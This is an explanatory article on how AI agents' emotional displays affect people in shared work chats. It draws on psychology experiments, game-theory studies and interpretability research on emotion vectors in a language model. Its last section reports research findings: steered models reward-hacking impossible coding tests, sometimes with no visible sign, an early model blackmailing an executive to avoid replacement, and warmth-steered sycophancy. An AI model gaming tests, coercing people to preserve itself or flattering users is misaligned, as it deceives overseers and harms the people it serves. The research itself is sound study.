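# Emotional displays by artificial agents in mixed human–AI groups

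## Emotional displays in groups of people and artificial agents

Artificial agents, programs that carry out tasks and write messages with little supervision, now take part in the same team chats, forums and shared documents as the people they work with. Many of their messages contain signs that people ordinarily read as emotion, such as an apology for an error, praise for a colleague's work, a joke, or a heart under somebody's post. Researchers study how these signs change people's trust, mood and coordination. Their work draws on organisational psychology, studies of how people behave around robots, and affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with recognising and simulating emotion. Most of this research does not need to settle whether an agent feels anything, because the effects being studied occur in the group's human members.

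In a hypothetical team of three, Ines, Marek and Joy share a chat with an agent that tracks their deadlines. A client report is due at noon, but Ines has not finished the tables. At five past twelve, the agent apologizes for not raising the alarm sooner, thanks Ines for her amazing work under pressure and adds a folded-hands emoji. Ines is relieved and reacts with a heart. Marek, who stayed up late to finish his part on time and got no thanks, reads the praise as a reward for being late and writes that he will know what to do next time. Joy, who manages the team, takes the apology to mean that the reminders failed and tells Marek to drop it. Ten minutes after the agent's post, the tables are still unfinished and two colleagues are annoyed with each other, though nobody is discussing the agent. If the agent had instead said it was worried about losing the client, Marek might have stayed quiet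 and Joy might have called the client in a panic.

### Terms

The team and its agent form a mixed group, a group in which people and at least one artificial agent take part and can all affect one another. A spell-checker that each of the three used privately would not make the group mixed. Their chat is a shared channel, a digital space such as a team chat or forum thread where all members see the same messages. The same praise in a private message would have pleased Ines without involving Marek. The agent is an AI teammate, an agent placed in a group as a participant that can speak unprompted. The term describes a position in the group and does not imply personhood.

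An emotional display is any outward sign that others read as emotion, such as wording, an emoji, an apology, a tone of voice or a facial expression. A one-word reply with a full stop counts as a display if colleagues see irritation in it, whatever its author intended. Felt emotion is the subjective experience of emotion. People can have either without the other, as when a host smiles through boredom or an employee hides anger from a manager, but in ordinary life the two occur together often enough that a display is fair evidence of a feeling.

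With an artificial agent, that evidence is much weaker. *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (Koch, Nahulan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the position that agents have no intrinsic emotional states but can still simulate emotional behaviour well enough to shift a group's mood. The paper does not test whether agents have feelings. Researchers still dispute what, if anything, inside a language model corresponds to its emotional words, but the claim about the group's mood does not depend on the answer.

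### Agents now on sale

Commercial products already come close to the agent in the example. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in beta in June 2026, joins chosen channels in the workplace messaging service Slack. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that everybody can address and watch. An optional "ambient" setting lets it post without being asked, for instance to follow up on a task that has gone quiet, such as one that has missed its deadline. The announcement lists controls over data access, memory and spending, but none over tone.

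OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team can add to its Slack channels. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026), an agent mentioned once in a thread can answer relevant later messages there without being mentioned again, unless its creator turns this off. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) covers the August launch of Slack Code, which brings coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel into channels where a whole team can watch and steer them. In late September, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. In its December update on Teams, Microsoft (2026) invites customers to bring agents into chats, channels and meetings "as digital teammates".

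These products differ in how often they speak without being prompted. An agent that answers only when somebody tags it is an AI teammate in a limited sense, since people choose when it displays emotion. An agent in ambient mode can post without being tagged, so it can express sympathy about a missed deadline while people are still angry.

### The signals an agent can send

In text, an agent has rather few means of showing emotion:

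- Word choice. "We missed it" and "Ines missed it" report one event in two moods.
- Punctuation. Many readers find "Thanks!" friendly and "Thanks." curt.
- Emojis, either inside a message or as a reaction under somebody else's.
- Apologies. These express regret and also place blame. The agent's apology in the example moved the fault away from Ines.
- Praise. Before an audience it ranks people as well as thanking them.
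- Timing. A consoling message after five minutes reads differently from the same message the next morning, and colleagues can read silence as coldness.

Engineers have begun to treat such signals as adjustable settings. In the system Koch and colleagues propose, each agent classifies a person's mood from the wording of their conversation and sends a summary to the other agents. The system clusters these readings to find the prevailing mood and chooses how the agents should respond, such as with encouragement, empathy or gentle humour. It then checks how people's mood changed and adjusts the style of language, the timing of messages and which agent speaks. An agent built this way would have apologised to Ines as part of a plan to influence the mood of the whole channel.

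An agent with a voice can express emotion through pitch, loudness, tempo and pauses. An animated face adds smiles, frowns and the direction of gaze, and a robot with a body can also lean in, turn away, slump or gesture. Moore (2026), in *You'll soon be able to talk to Slack*, reported in September that two-way voice chat was coming to the service. Agents in office software that can now express cheerfulness only in text, such as with an exclamation mark, may soon be able to do so by voice.

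### A performed mood that spread

Psychologists studied how one member's emotional display can change a group well before artificial agents joined team chats. Emotional contagion is the spread of a mood from one group member to another, often without deliberate thought. Field studies in the late 1990s found that the moods of nurses, accountants and professional cricketers rose and fell with those of their teammates. Such studies cannot easily show who influenced whom. To test that, researchers had to introduce a mood into a group from outside.

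In *The Ripple Effect*, Barsade (2002) randomly assigned 94 business undergraduates to 29 groups of two to four, then added to each group an actor, a male drama student whom the others took for a fellow participant. Each group acted as a salary committee. Each member represented one employee and had to win that employee a large bonus while also spending the company's limited money well. If a group failed to agree within 30 minutes, nobody would get a bonus.

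The actor spoke first in every group and gave the same two-to-three-minute speech for his candidate, but depending on the group he acted cheerfully enthusiastic, serenely warm, irritable and hostile, or sluggish and depressed. He smiled often in the two pleasant roles and never in the two unpleasant ones. In the energetic roles he sat upright, spoke fast and looked people in the eye, while in the others he slouched, spoke slowly and avoided their gaze. He had instructions to ask for the same amount of money in every role and to leave decisions to the others, so that any difference between groups would come from his mood rather than his bargaining.

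The mood the actor displayed spread to the students. On a nine-point scale, students' pleasant mood rose by an average of 0.41 points between the start and the second half of the exercise when the actor was pleasant, and fell by 0.26 when he was unpleasant. The gap is modest, roughly six-tenths of a standard deviation of the individual changes. Trained coders also found a difference when they watched video of the students without seeing the actor or knowing which role he was playing. On a five-point scale, they rated the students' pleasant mood at 2.75 in the pleasant groups and 2.33 in the unpleasant ones.

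Barsade expected unpleasant moods to spread more strongly than pleasant ones, and energetic displays more strongly than quiet ones, but she found neither effect. Later writers sometimes get this wrong. Koch and colleagues, for example, add to their account of the study that negative emotions often spread faster and further.

When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, most of the students guessed negotiation or group dynamics, and only one suspected that somebody in the room was a plant. They had noticed the actor's mood, rating him far more pleasant in the pleasant roles, but did not connect it with their own behaviour. Barsade (2014) recalls in *Faster than a Speeding Text*, a short account for managers, that students explained their decisions by their own skill at negotiating or by the merits of the candidates.

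The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effects of a group's mood. Groups that the coders judged to be in a pleasanter mood also looked more cooperative to them (a correlation of 0.44) and less prone to conflict (−0.42), and divided the money more evenly. But only the actor's behavior was randomly assigned, so a group may have been in a good mood because it was getting along well. The actor's pleasantness also had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how cooperative the students found one another. Barsade's account for managers presents better cooperation as a result of the positive displays, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

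Barsade's result makes emotional contagion from an artificial agent plausible, but the size of the effect in a text chat is unknown. The actor in her experiment changed his voice, face and posture while keeping his prepared words fixed, and the students believed he was one of them. A text agent can change only its words. Barsade regarded nonverbal cues as the main carriers of emotion, and cited an estimate that words supply 7 percent of our understanding of another person's feelings. That figure comes from narrow laboratory tasks and cannot sensibly be applied to text, but it is fair to worry that emotion spreads less easily through words alone. The best-known evidence that mood spreads through text is a Facebook experiment in which people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones. The shifts were far below one percent of the words people wrote, and a count of positive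 and negative words is a crude measure of mood.

### Surface acting

Barsade controlled the origin of the mood that spread from her actor, which came from a script and not from events in the room. Her study doesn't show that the actor felt nothing, since she reports no measure of his feelings and somebody who smiles and jokes for half an hour may well cheer up.

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild had distinguished surface acting from deep acting two decades earlier in *The Managed Heart*. Surface acting is showing an emotion one does not feel, usually because a role requires it. In deep acting, people work on the feeling itself until the display comes naturally. Her best-known case was flight attendants, whose smiles "are part of the job", as Scambler puts it in *Sociological Theorists*. An employer can ask for either kind of acting but can observe only the display, as Simply Psychology's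 *Emotional Labor theory* notes of organisations in general. Passengers, too, can generally observe only the display.

People also influence groups with emotion they do not feel, and workplaces have long paid them to do it, so an agent's unfelt apology is less new than it first appears. The two cases are alike in the display and its audience but differ in what lies behind the display. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger has some other feeling to cover, gets tired of covering it, and sometimes lets it show. These lapses help the audience judge how much weight to give a smile. Research on service work suggests that customers catch less of an employee's good mood when the display looks insincere. An agent can thank people in fifty channels at once without any sign of strain, so those people have to discount its warmth by some other means, such as what they know about the software,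 or else take it at face value.

### Liking, trust and teamwork

Whether an emotional display succeeds depends on the outcome measured. Ines probably likes the agent better after its message. Joy trusts its work less, because she learned from the apology that its reminders had failed. Ines and Marek are getting on worse than they were at noon. A survey that measured only how friendly the agent seemed might count the display as a success.

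How much people like the agent is the easiest of these outcomes to measure, usually with a rating scale after a short session. Trust in its work is better measured by observing whether people follow its advice and whether they check what it produces. More trust is an improvement only if the work is good enough to justify it. How well the people work with one another is the hardest to study, because it requires a group with a real task and a record of how its human members worked together, such as who helped whom, who stopped talking and whether they finished the task.

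When Barsade's human actor was pleasant, students in his group tended to rate their own performance higher (a correlation of 0.21), but his pleasantness was almost uncorrelated with how much their fellow members thought they had contributed (0.01). Nobody scored the quality of the decisions against an outside standard. Studies with artificial agents often have a similar gap. Koch and colleagues cite a 2014 quiz game in which two people played alongside two agents, and agents that expressed empathy raised both the players' satisfaction and the number of contributions they made. Those gains are useful in a quiz, but a team writing a report could be happier and talk more while producing worse work.

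## How a display can influence people without a feeling behind it

The agent's apology for the late report relieved Ines, while Joy took it as evidence about the reminders. The Dutch social psychologist Gerben van Kleef built his theory of "emotions as social information" (EASI) around this difference. *How emotions regulate social life* (van Kleef, 2009) proposes that an emotional display changes what observers do by stirring feelings in them, by leading them to draw inferences, or both.

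### Two routes

Emotional contagion is the best-known part of the first route. *The Social Effects of Emotions*, a review by van Kleef and Côté (2022), also includes feelings that respond to a display without copying it, such as compassion for someone in distress or fear of someone angry. It includes liking and disliking as well, since people generally warm to those who look happy.

The second route is inference from emotion, in which observers use another's display as evidence of what they intend, believe or will do next. Observers also draw inferences about themselves. In one laboratory study that van Kleef and Côté describe, a leader gave work groups the same feedback either happily or angrily. Groups with the happy leader concluded that they had done better.

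Inference takes more mental effort than catching a mood, so according to the theory it has more influence when observers have the time and motivation to think about a display and consider it appropriate. Observers who are hurried, indifferent or offended rely more on their emotional reactions. The experiment with the leader supports this. Teams inclined to think things through performed better after angry feedback, because they concluded that their work had fallen short. Teams less inclined to do so performed better after happy feedback, because they caught the leader's good mood and liked the leader more.

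People rely more on inference when a situation is ambiguous. Van Kleef and his colleagues have also argued that displays work more through observers' own feelings in cooperative settings, and more through inference in competitive ones. A team chat is mostly cooperative, which would favour feelings, but a missed deadline with no agreed culprit gives everybody a reason to look for clues.

A study of service work suggests that the two routes might affect different members of an agent's audience. Customers who gave an encounter little thought became more loyal when the employee displayed stronger happiness, while those who thought about it more responded to how authentic the happiness looked. If readers of a team chat behave the same way, adding exclamation marks will have the most influence on people who skim the messages.

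### Displays and the feelings people see in them

Psychologists disagree about what emotional displays express, even in people. Ross Buck holds that faces show inner feeling. Alan Fridlund holds that people use displays to pursue social goals, so crying is a way to seek support whether or not the person is distressed. Van Kleef and Côté argue that this dispute matters little for how displays affect others, since people tend to console someone who is crying whichever view is right.

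An agent may post a sad emoji because its designer chose it, without having a feeling or social goal of its own. The emoji can still influence people through contagion if they pick up on it, and through inference if they take it to mean something.

The audience's beliefs about the feeling matter a good deal more. Van Kleef and Côté report that people trust and cooperate with partners less when the partners' smiles or anger look inauthentic. Colleagues also judge employees who rely on surface acting to be less sincere than those who try to change what they feel. The theory treats a display that looks fake as inappropriate, so the audience's irritation outweighs whatever it might have learned from the display.

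It is unclear what this implies for an agent that everyone knows is software. Its colleagues might regard all its warmth as fake, or they might not expect sincerity from a program, just as few people resent a recorded message for thanking them for their patience.

### Social habits applied to machines

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people apply the social habits they learned with other people to computers, even while knowing that computers are machines. In the best-known experiment from this line of work, people used a tutoring program and then rated it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different computer or a sheet of paper, as if they were being polite to it. The participants denied doing this. Nass and Youngme Moon later attributed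 the behaviour to mindlessness, meaning that a few cues, such as the use of language, trigger a social habit before people consider whether it fits.

Some critics questioned the explanation, suggesting, for example, that polite participants might have had the programmer in mind, although Nass and Moon argued against that reading. Others think the claim is out of date. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argued in 2020 that people have now used interactive machines for decades and have formed habits specific to them, so they need not rely on habits learned from dealing with other people. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found no politeness towards a desktop computer. She suggested that such effects occur with technology that is still new to its users. If she is right, people may respond socially to agents in team chats today but stop once the agents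 become familiar.

This dispute bears more on the first route than on the second. A mindless habit could explain why a program's praise cheers somebody up, but inference doesn't depend on such a habit, since Joy can know that the agent is software and still reason about what its apology predicts.

### Reasoning backwards from a display

According to appraisal theories, emotions arise when people judge an event against their goals. People feel joy when an event serves their goals. When it obstructs them, they feel sadness, anger if they blame someone else, or regret if they blame themselves. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues proposed that observers use reverse appraisal, in which they infer a person's state of mind from the event and the emotion the person shows, including the goals that would produce such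 a reaction.

The team, which included the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch, tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the first experiment, 40 participants each played 25 rounds against Ethan, a virtual character with an animated face. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice.

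For half of the participants, Ethan showed joy when both had cooperated and regret when he had exploited them. For the other half, he showed joy when he had exploited them and regret when both had cooperated. Participants cooperated in 45 percent of rounds with the first Ethan and 24 percent with the second. The effect of a smile evidently depended on the event that preceded it. The sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

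The second experiment is closer to the situation of an agent that can only write. De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people online to imagine that a first round had just ended. Ethan then responded with a facial expression, typed words such as "I like this outcome", both, or neither. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next.

| Outcome of the round and Ethan's reaction | No reaction shown | Face | Typed words | Both |
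|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

Typed regret after an exploitation raised expectations at least as much as a regretful face did. Joy after an exploitation made no difference, perhaps because participants had already learned enough from the exploitation itself. Two later experiments examined how people reasoned from the displays. In one, 1,256 people rated what Ethan thought of the outcome. They read his face much as appraisal theories predict, taking anger to mean that he blamed them and regret to mean that he blamed himself. In the other, 426 people saw only a neutral face and sentences typed as if in a chat, and their expectations followed nearly the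 same pattern as with emotional faces.

These results are good evidence that people can reason this way, but weaker evidence that they usually do. Most participants judged a single imagined round, and a game with clear rules and payoffs encourages calculation. De Melo and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up may have favoured reverse appraisal, and that feelings might matter more among teammates. They also did not measure participants' own emotions, so they could not compare the two routes directly.

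de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, did measure both. They had 321 people play 20 rounds with what they believed was another participant but was in fact a computer script. After each round, players reported how they felt and how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate next. Cooperative displays raised the players' cooperation rate by about a tenth, and expectations about the partner accounted for more than half of that effect. The players' own joy played a smaller part.

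The displays changed players' behavior when the partner was generous but had no detectable effect when it was extortionate. The generous partner followed a script that rewarded cooperation and punished defection only mildly. The extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep players cooperating while it took the larger share. Players also rated the extortionate partner's emotions as less genuine (3.98 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale). The standard test for a difference between the two partners narrowly missed statistical significance, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the theory's prediction that people discount a display they consider false.

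*The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* describes a similar game with a more mixed result. A partner's displays strongly affected how people said they felt, but the partner's earlier choices drove people's decisions. A display can evidently change a person's mood without changing their decisions much.

### When regret is informative

A display of regret can help an observer judge whether a partner is cooperative, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose 100 partners have just defected, and half of them are cooperative. If 70 percent of the cooperative partners and 20 percent of the others show regret, then 35 cooperative partners and 10 others show it. An observer who sees regret should therefore raise the estimated probability that the partner is cooperative from 0.5 to 35/45, or 0.78. If the partner shows no regret, the estimate should fall to 15/55, or 0.27.

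Now suppose a script makes all 100 partners, cooperative or not, show regret after every defection. Because 50 of them are cooperative, the estimate stays at 0.5.

The calculation contains no term for feeling. A display is informative because of its link to conduct. If all 100 partners felt regret and showed it, the observer would again learn nothing, because the uncooperative ones would look the same as the cooperative ones. A program that feels nothing could still send an informative apology if its developers made it apologise only after it had found and corrected the fault in its reminders.

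Observers can also be wrong about that link. Someone who doesn't know about the script and applies the 70 and 20 percent figures from experience with people will move to 0.78, when the evidence supports only 0.5. The apology influences them even though it gives them no information.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, applied this kind of updating to a longer game. Their model estimates how much weight a partner gives to other people's payoffs as well as their own. It starts from the partner's reputation and revises the estimate after every choice and display. In one example, a partner with a bad reputation behaved generously and showed cooperative emotions, and by the twentieth round the model estimated a 0.69 chance of further cooperation.

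The researchers compared the model's estimates with the ratings that 711 people had given their partners at the end of such a game, and found a correlation of 0.36. Terada and colleagues describe this as close alignment, which is generous, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in ratings. People seem to combine conduct and displays in roughly the direction the model predicts, but they may do so in a quite different way.

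### Contagion from an agent that never changes its tone

The traditional explanation of emotional contagion is that people copy one another's faces and postures, and the copied expression then produces the feeling. This cannot happen in a text chat, and Van Kleef and Côté call the evidence for it "mixed at best" even face to face. They also cite studies in which moods spread without any face to copy. People felt more depressed after a telephone call with a depressed person, and anger and happiness spread through text messages in online teamwork and bargaining.

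Two other mechanisms could work in text, though van Kleef and Côté note that direct causal evidence for them is scarce. One is perspective taking, in which people imagine themselves in another's position. The other is social appraisal, in which people use someone's reaction to judge how serious a situation is and then feel accordingly. If the agent writes that it is worried about losing the client, Joy starts to think the client might leave and becomes anxious too. Social appraisal makes the two routes harder to separate, because Joy's anxiety comes from a conclusion about the client.

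A simple averaging model can illustrate how contagion might build up over many messages. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could reach agreement if its members repeatedly moved their opinions towards a weighted average of everybody's. The version here applies his idea to mood and, like the example about regret, uses invented numbers.

Three people start at mood 0, and an agent in their channel always displays mood 1. In each round, every person moves 20 percent of the way towards the average of the other three members. The people start alike and follow the same rule, so they always share the same mood, m. For each person, the other members are two people at m and the agent at 1, with an average of (2m + 1)/3. That average is (1 − m)/3 above the person's own mood, so each round raises their mood by (1 − m)/15, which is one fifteenth of the remaining gap. After ten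 rounds the people have covered almost exactly half the distance to 1, and in the long run they approach 1.

An ordinary colleague who began equally cheerful would have much less effect. If the fourth member also moved 20 percent of the way towards the others each round, all four would settle at 0.25, the average of their starting moods. The agent brings the group to 1 because its display never changes. Barsade's actor also kept to a scripted mood, but only for half an hour.

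People also have temperaments and lives outside the channel. Suppose that after each round of averaging, everybody drifts 10 percent of the way back to their own baseline of 0. The group's mood then settles where the two pulls cancel, at m = 0.9 × (14m + 1)/15, or 0.375. If both pulls act at the same moment, the answer is 0.4. This drift limits the agent's influence, which still lasts as long as the agent keeps posting. Once the agent stops, the mood it created halves in about seven rounds. Group size also matters. With ten people and one agent, the same rules give a mood of only 0.15.

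The outcome depends heavily on the averaging rule. *Wrong Face, Wrong Move* (Freire-Obregón, 2025) instead simulated contagion with a threshold, in which a member can adopt an emotion only when at least 70 percent of its neighbours appear to show it. Under that rule, a lone cheerful agent among three people would change nobody, because it is only one of the three neighbours each person sees. The averaging model also assumes that people give the agent's hundredth cheerful message as much weight as its first. Real colleagues would probably start to ignore the messages, and the example about regret suggests that they should, because a display that never varies carries no information.

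### Regret and reputation

In a group, a display can also affect how people who were not its target later treat the sender. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) describes an experiment on this. Each participant first learned whether a partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, then played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a computer script that was generous or extortionate. The script showed cooperative, competitive or no emotions through a virtual face. Terada and colleagues later used ratings from 711 participants in this experiment.

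The partner's conduct explained more than ten times as much of the variation in final ratings as its displays did. Still, extortionate partners who began with a good reputation kept it if they showed cooperative emotions, such as regret after exploiting the participant. Partners with a bad reputation needed both generous conduct and cooperative displays to end up with a good one.

Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues (2025) based a computer simulation, with no human participants, on this finding in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*. Fifty simulated players meet in pairs, and each follows one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with players of good reputation, or cooperate only with those of bad reputation. Each also has a fixed pattern of displays, either cooperative or competitive. Players tend to copy the strategy and displays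 of others who score better, so successful combinations spread.

The study compared two rules for judging a player. Under the simpler rule, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one. The emotional rule is the same, except that a player with a good reputation who defects but shows cooperative emotions keeps the good reputation. This helps because simulated players make mistakes. Under the simpler rule, one accidental defection damages a player's reputation and can set off a series of refusals to cooperate. The emotional rule prevents this damage when a player with a good reputation shows regret.

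A player who always defects and always shows regret can also exploit the exception, because nothing in the model detects feigned regret. This tactic has limited success because the emotional rule applies only part of the time. In the remaining judgements the simple rule applies, so the display has no effect and the defector gets a bad reputation. An honest player who defects by accident can also get a bad reputation this way, but honest players rarely defect, while habitual defectors face this risk in every game.

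Cooperation rose as displays were considered in more of the judgements, up to somewhere above 90 percent of them. When displays were considered in every judgement, cooperation collapsed. A defector with a good reputation could then keep it indefinitely by showing regret, without reducing its payoff, and constant defection became the most common strategy. In his own summary of the work, *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?*, Gratch (2025) writes that defectors who feigned cooperative emotions were "identified and punished over time". They were punished, but they were identified by their defections, in judgements that ignored their emotional displays.

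The closest equivalent in an office would be a team that accepts every apology from its agent and never checks whether the reminders have improved. The simulation cannot show how often real teams do this. Its main result also depends on a weak baseline, because the simple rule is known to cope badly with mistakes. In preliminary tests, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried a stricter rule called stern judging, which takes into account whether the other player deserved cooperation. That rule withstood errors so well that adding emotional displays brought no benefit.

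## What lies behind a language model's emotional words

Ethan's smiles and regret followed a script, and the simulated defectors showed regret because of a fixed rule. A language model usually has no such script. The calculations that produce "sorry, I should have raised this sooner" also determine what an agent does next about its reminders. Koch and colleagues start from the premise that agents have no intrinsic emotional states, which combines two claims. The first is that nothing inside the agent both corresponds to its emotional words and affects its conduct. Researchers can test this by examining a model's internals, and the results so far count against it. The second is that the agent feels nothing, which researchers have no agreed way to test.

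An apology in a team chat may involve a display, an internal representation and a felt emotion. An internal representation of regret would be a pattern in the model's calculations that stands for the concept and can influence what the model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They use the term "functional emotion" for emotion-like behaviour driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, without claiming that the model feels anything.

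Developers do not have to build these representations deliberately. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. It predicts better if it represents the writer's emotion, since an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers teach the model to write as a particular character, the assistant, but they cannot specify what the character should do in every situation. The model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

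### From stories to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, each building on the one before. Each list is a vector, with a direction and a length, and many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions.

To find the directions for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that a character's desperation had to come across through actions, thoughts and dialogue. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.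 The vector for "desperate" is a difference between averages:

*v*(desperate) = average activation in the desperate stories − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the directions in which activations varied most across emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce influences unrelated to emotion.

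A concept is more active when the model's activations point more closely along its vector. In one check, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors evidently respond to a message's meaning as well as its vocabulary.

### Steering

A vector could become active alongside a behaviour without influencing it, so researchers test for influence by steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it works and observe what changes. Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *sLu*, where *u* is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, *L* is the typical length of activations at that layer, and *s* is the chosen strength. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 percent as long as a typical activation,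 and a negative strength reverses its direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's stated preferences. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual chess formula, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time.

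This experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, which is high enough to distort how the model interprets text. At 0.3, a model steered with "blissful" described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may come from misreading the options. This is less of a concern for the misconduct tests, which used strengths of 0.1 or less.

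### Cheating without visible desperation

In these tests, the model faced seven programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. It could report the problem or resort to reward hacking, passing a task's tests by a trick that defeats their purpose. One task required a function that added up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. Most of the test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, which a simple formula can add up almost instantly. A function that checks the spacing of ten entries and then applies the formula passes the tests, but it gives wrong totals for lists whose spacing becomes irregular later on.

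Steering changed how often the model cheated across the seven tasks:

| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

On the adding task alone, the unsteered model cheated in 30 percent of attempts. Steering it towards "desperate" with a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 100 percent, and steering it away from "desperate" with the same strength lowered the rate to zero.

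In one transcript from the adding task, the model cheated under "desperate" steering without visible emotion. It worked methodically, noting that the last test was too slow, looking for a pattern in the inputs and applying the formula. When the researchers instead subtracted "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters and celebrated with an emoji. Someone reading the model's output would have seen a warning only in the second transcript.

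According to Anthropic's summary, desperation left no visible trace in some cases, but neither account gives their number. The transcript therefore shows that display and internal representation can differ, but not how often they do. The researchers had also induced the desperation themselves by steering the model. In an unsteered transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed test and less active once the trick had worked, which suggests that something similar can happen without intervention.

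A second test, on blackmail, produced a similar pattern. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 percent, while steering toward "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Strong steering toward "angry" made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in such tests.

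These results make it harder to infer what an agent has done from the emotion it expresses. Joy would be wrong to conclude from a calm progress report that the agent took no shortcuts.

### Warmth and agreement

Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering a model towards "happy", "loving" or even "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter people instead of being accurate. Steering it away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

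In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future and is scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model explains how coincidences can mislead people and suggests sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" at 0.1, the model tells the user to treat the ability as a gift and ends with a yellow heart. With "loving" at −0.1, it gives much the same sceptical advice as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

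An agent steered towards calm might therefore fake fewer test results but also be slower to tell Marek that his plan will fail. The finding comes from steering one model while it was running. Training a model to be warm is a different intervention, which itself reduces accuracy.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

An agent in a group has to deal with other people's emotions as well as choose its own tone. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, randomly assigning an emotion to each speaker. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since the vector for the assistant's anger during its own turn closely resembled the one for the user's anger during the user's turn, and dialogues between "Person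 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors.

The other-speaker vectors also seem to encode a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. When the researchers steered the model with "the other speaker is angry" as it answered a plain greeting, it apologised, and when they used "the other speaker is afraid", it offered reassurance. These examples are only suggestive, because several other continuations were garbled, but the similarities between vectors are consistent with them. The vector for another speaker's anger was closest to those for feeling sorry, guilty and docile oneself. The vector for another speaker's nervousness was closest to those for feeling impatient and grumpy, a less helpful combination.

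An agent might thus apologise because it represents somebody else's anger, without representing any fault in its own work. If the agent in the example apologised because the channel had become tense, Joy was wrong to conclude that its reminders had failed. However, the dialogues had only two speakers. In a separate test with short texts about two people in different moods, when the text referred back to one of them, the model reactivated its representation of that person's emotion. That ability would help in a shared channel, but the test did not include several people writing to the model and to one another.

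The vectors also track emotion in the current passage rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the assistant's once the story ends. To look for a more permanent state, the researchers trained a detector on dialogues in which speakers showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified the right emotion among 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

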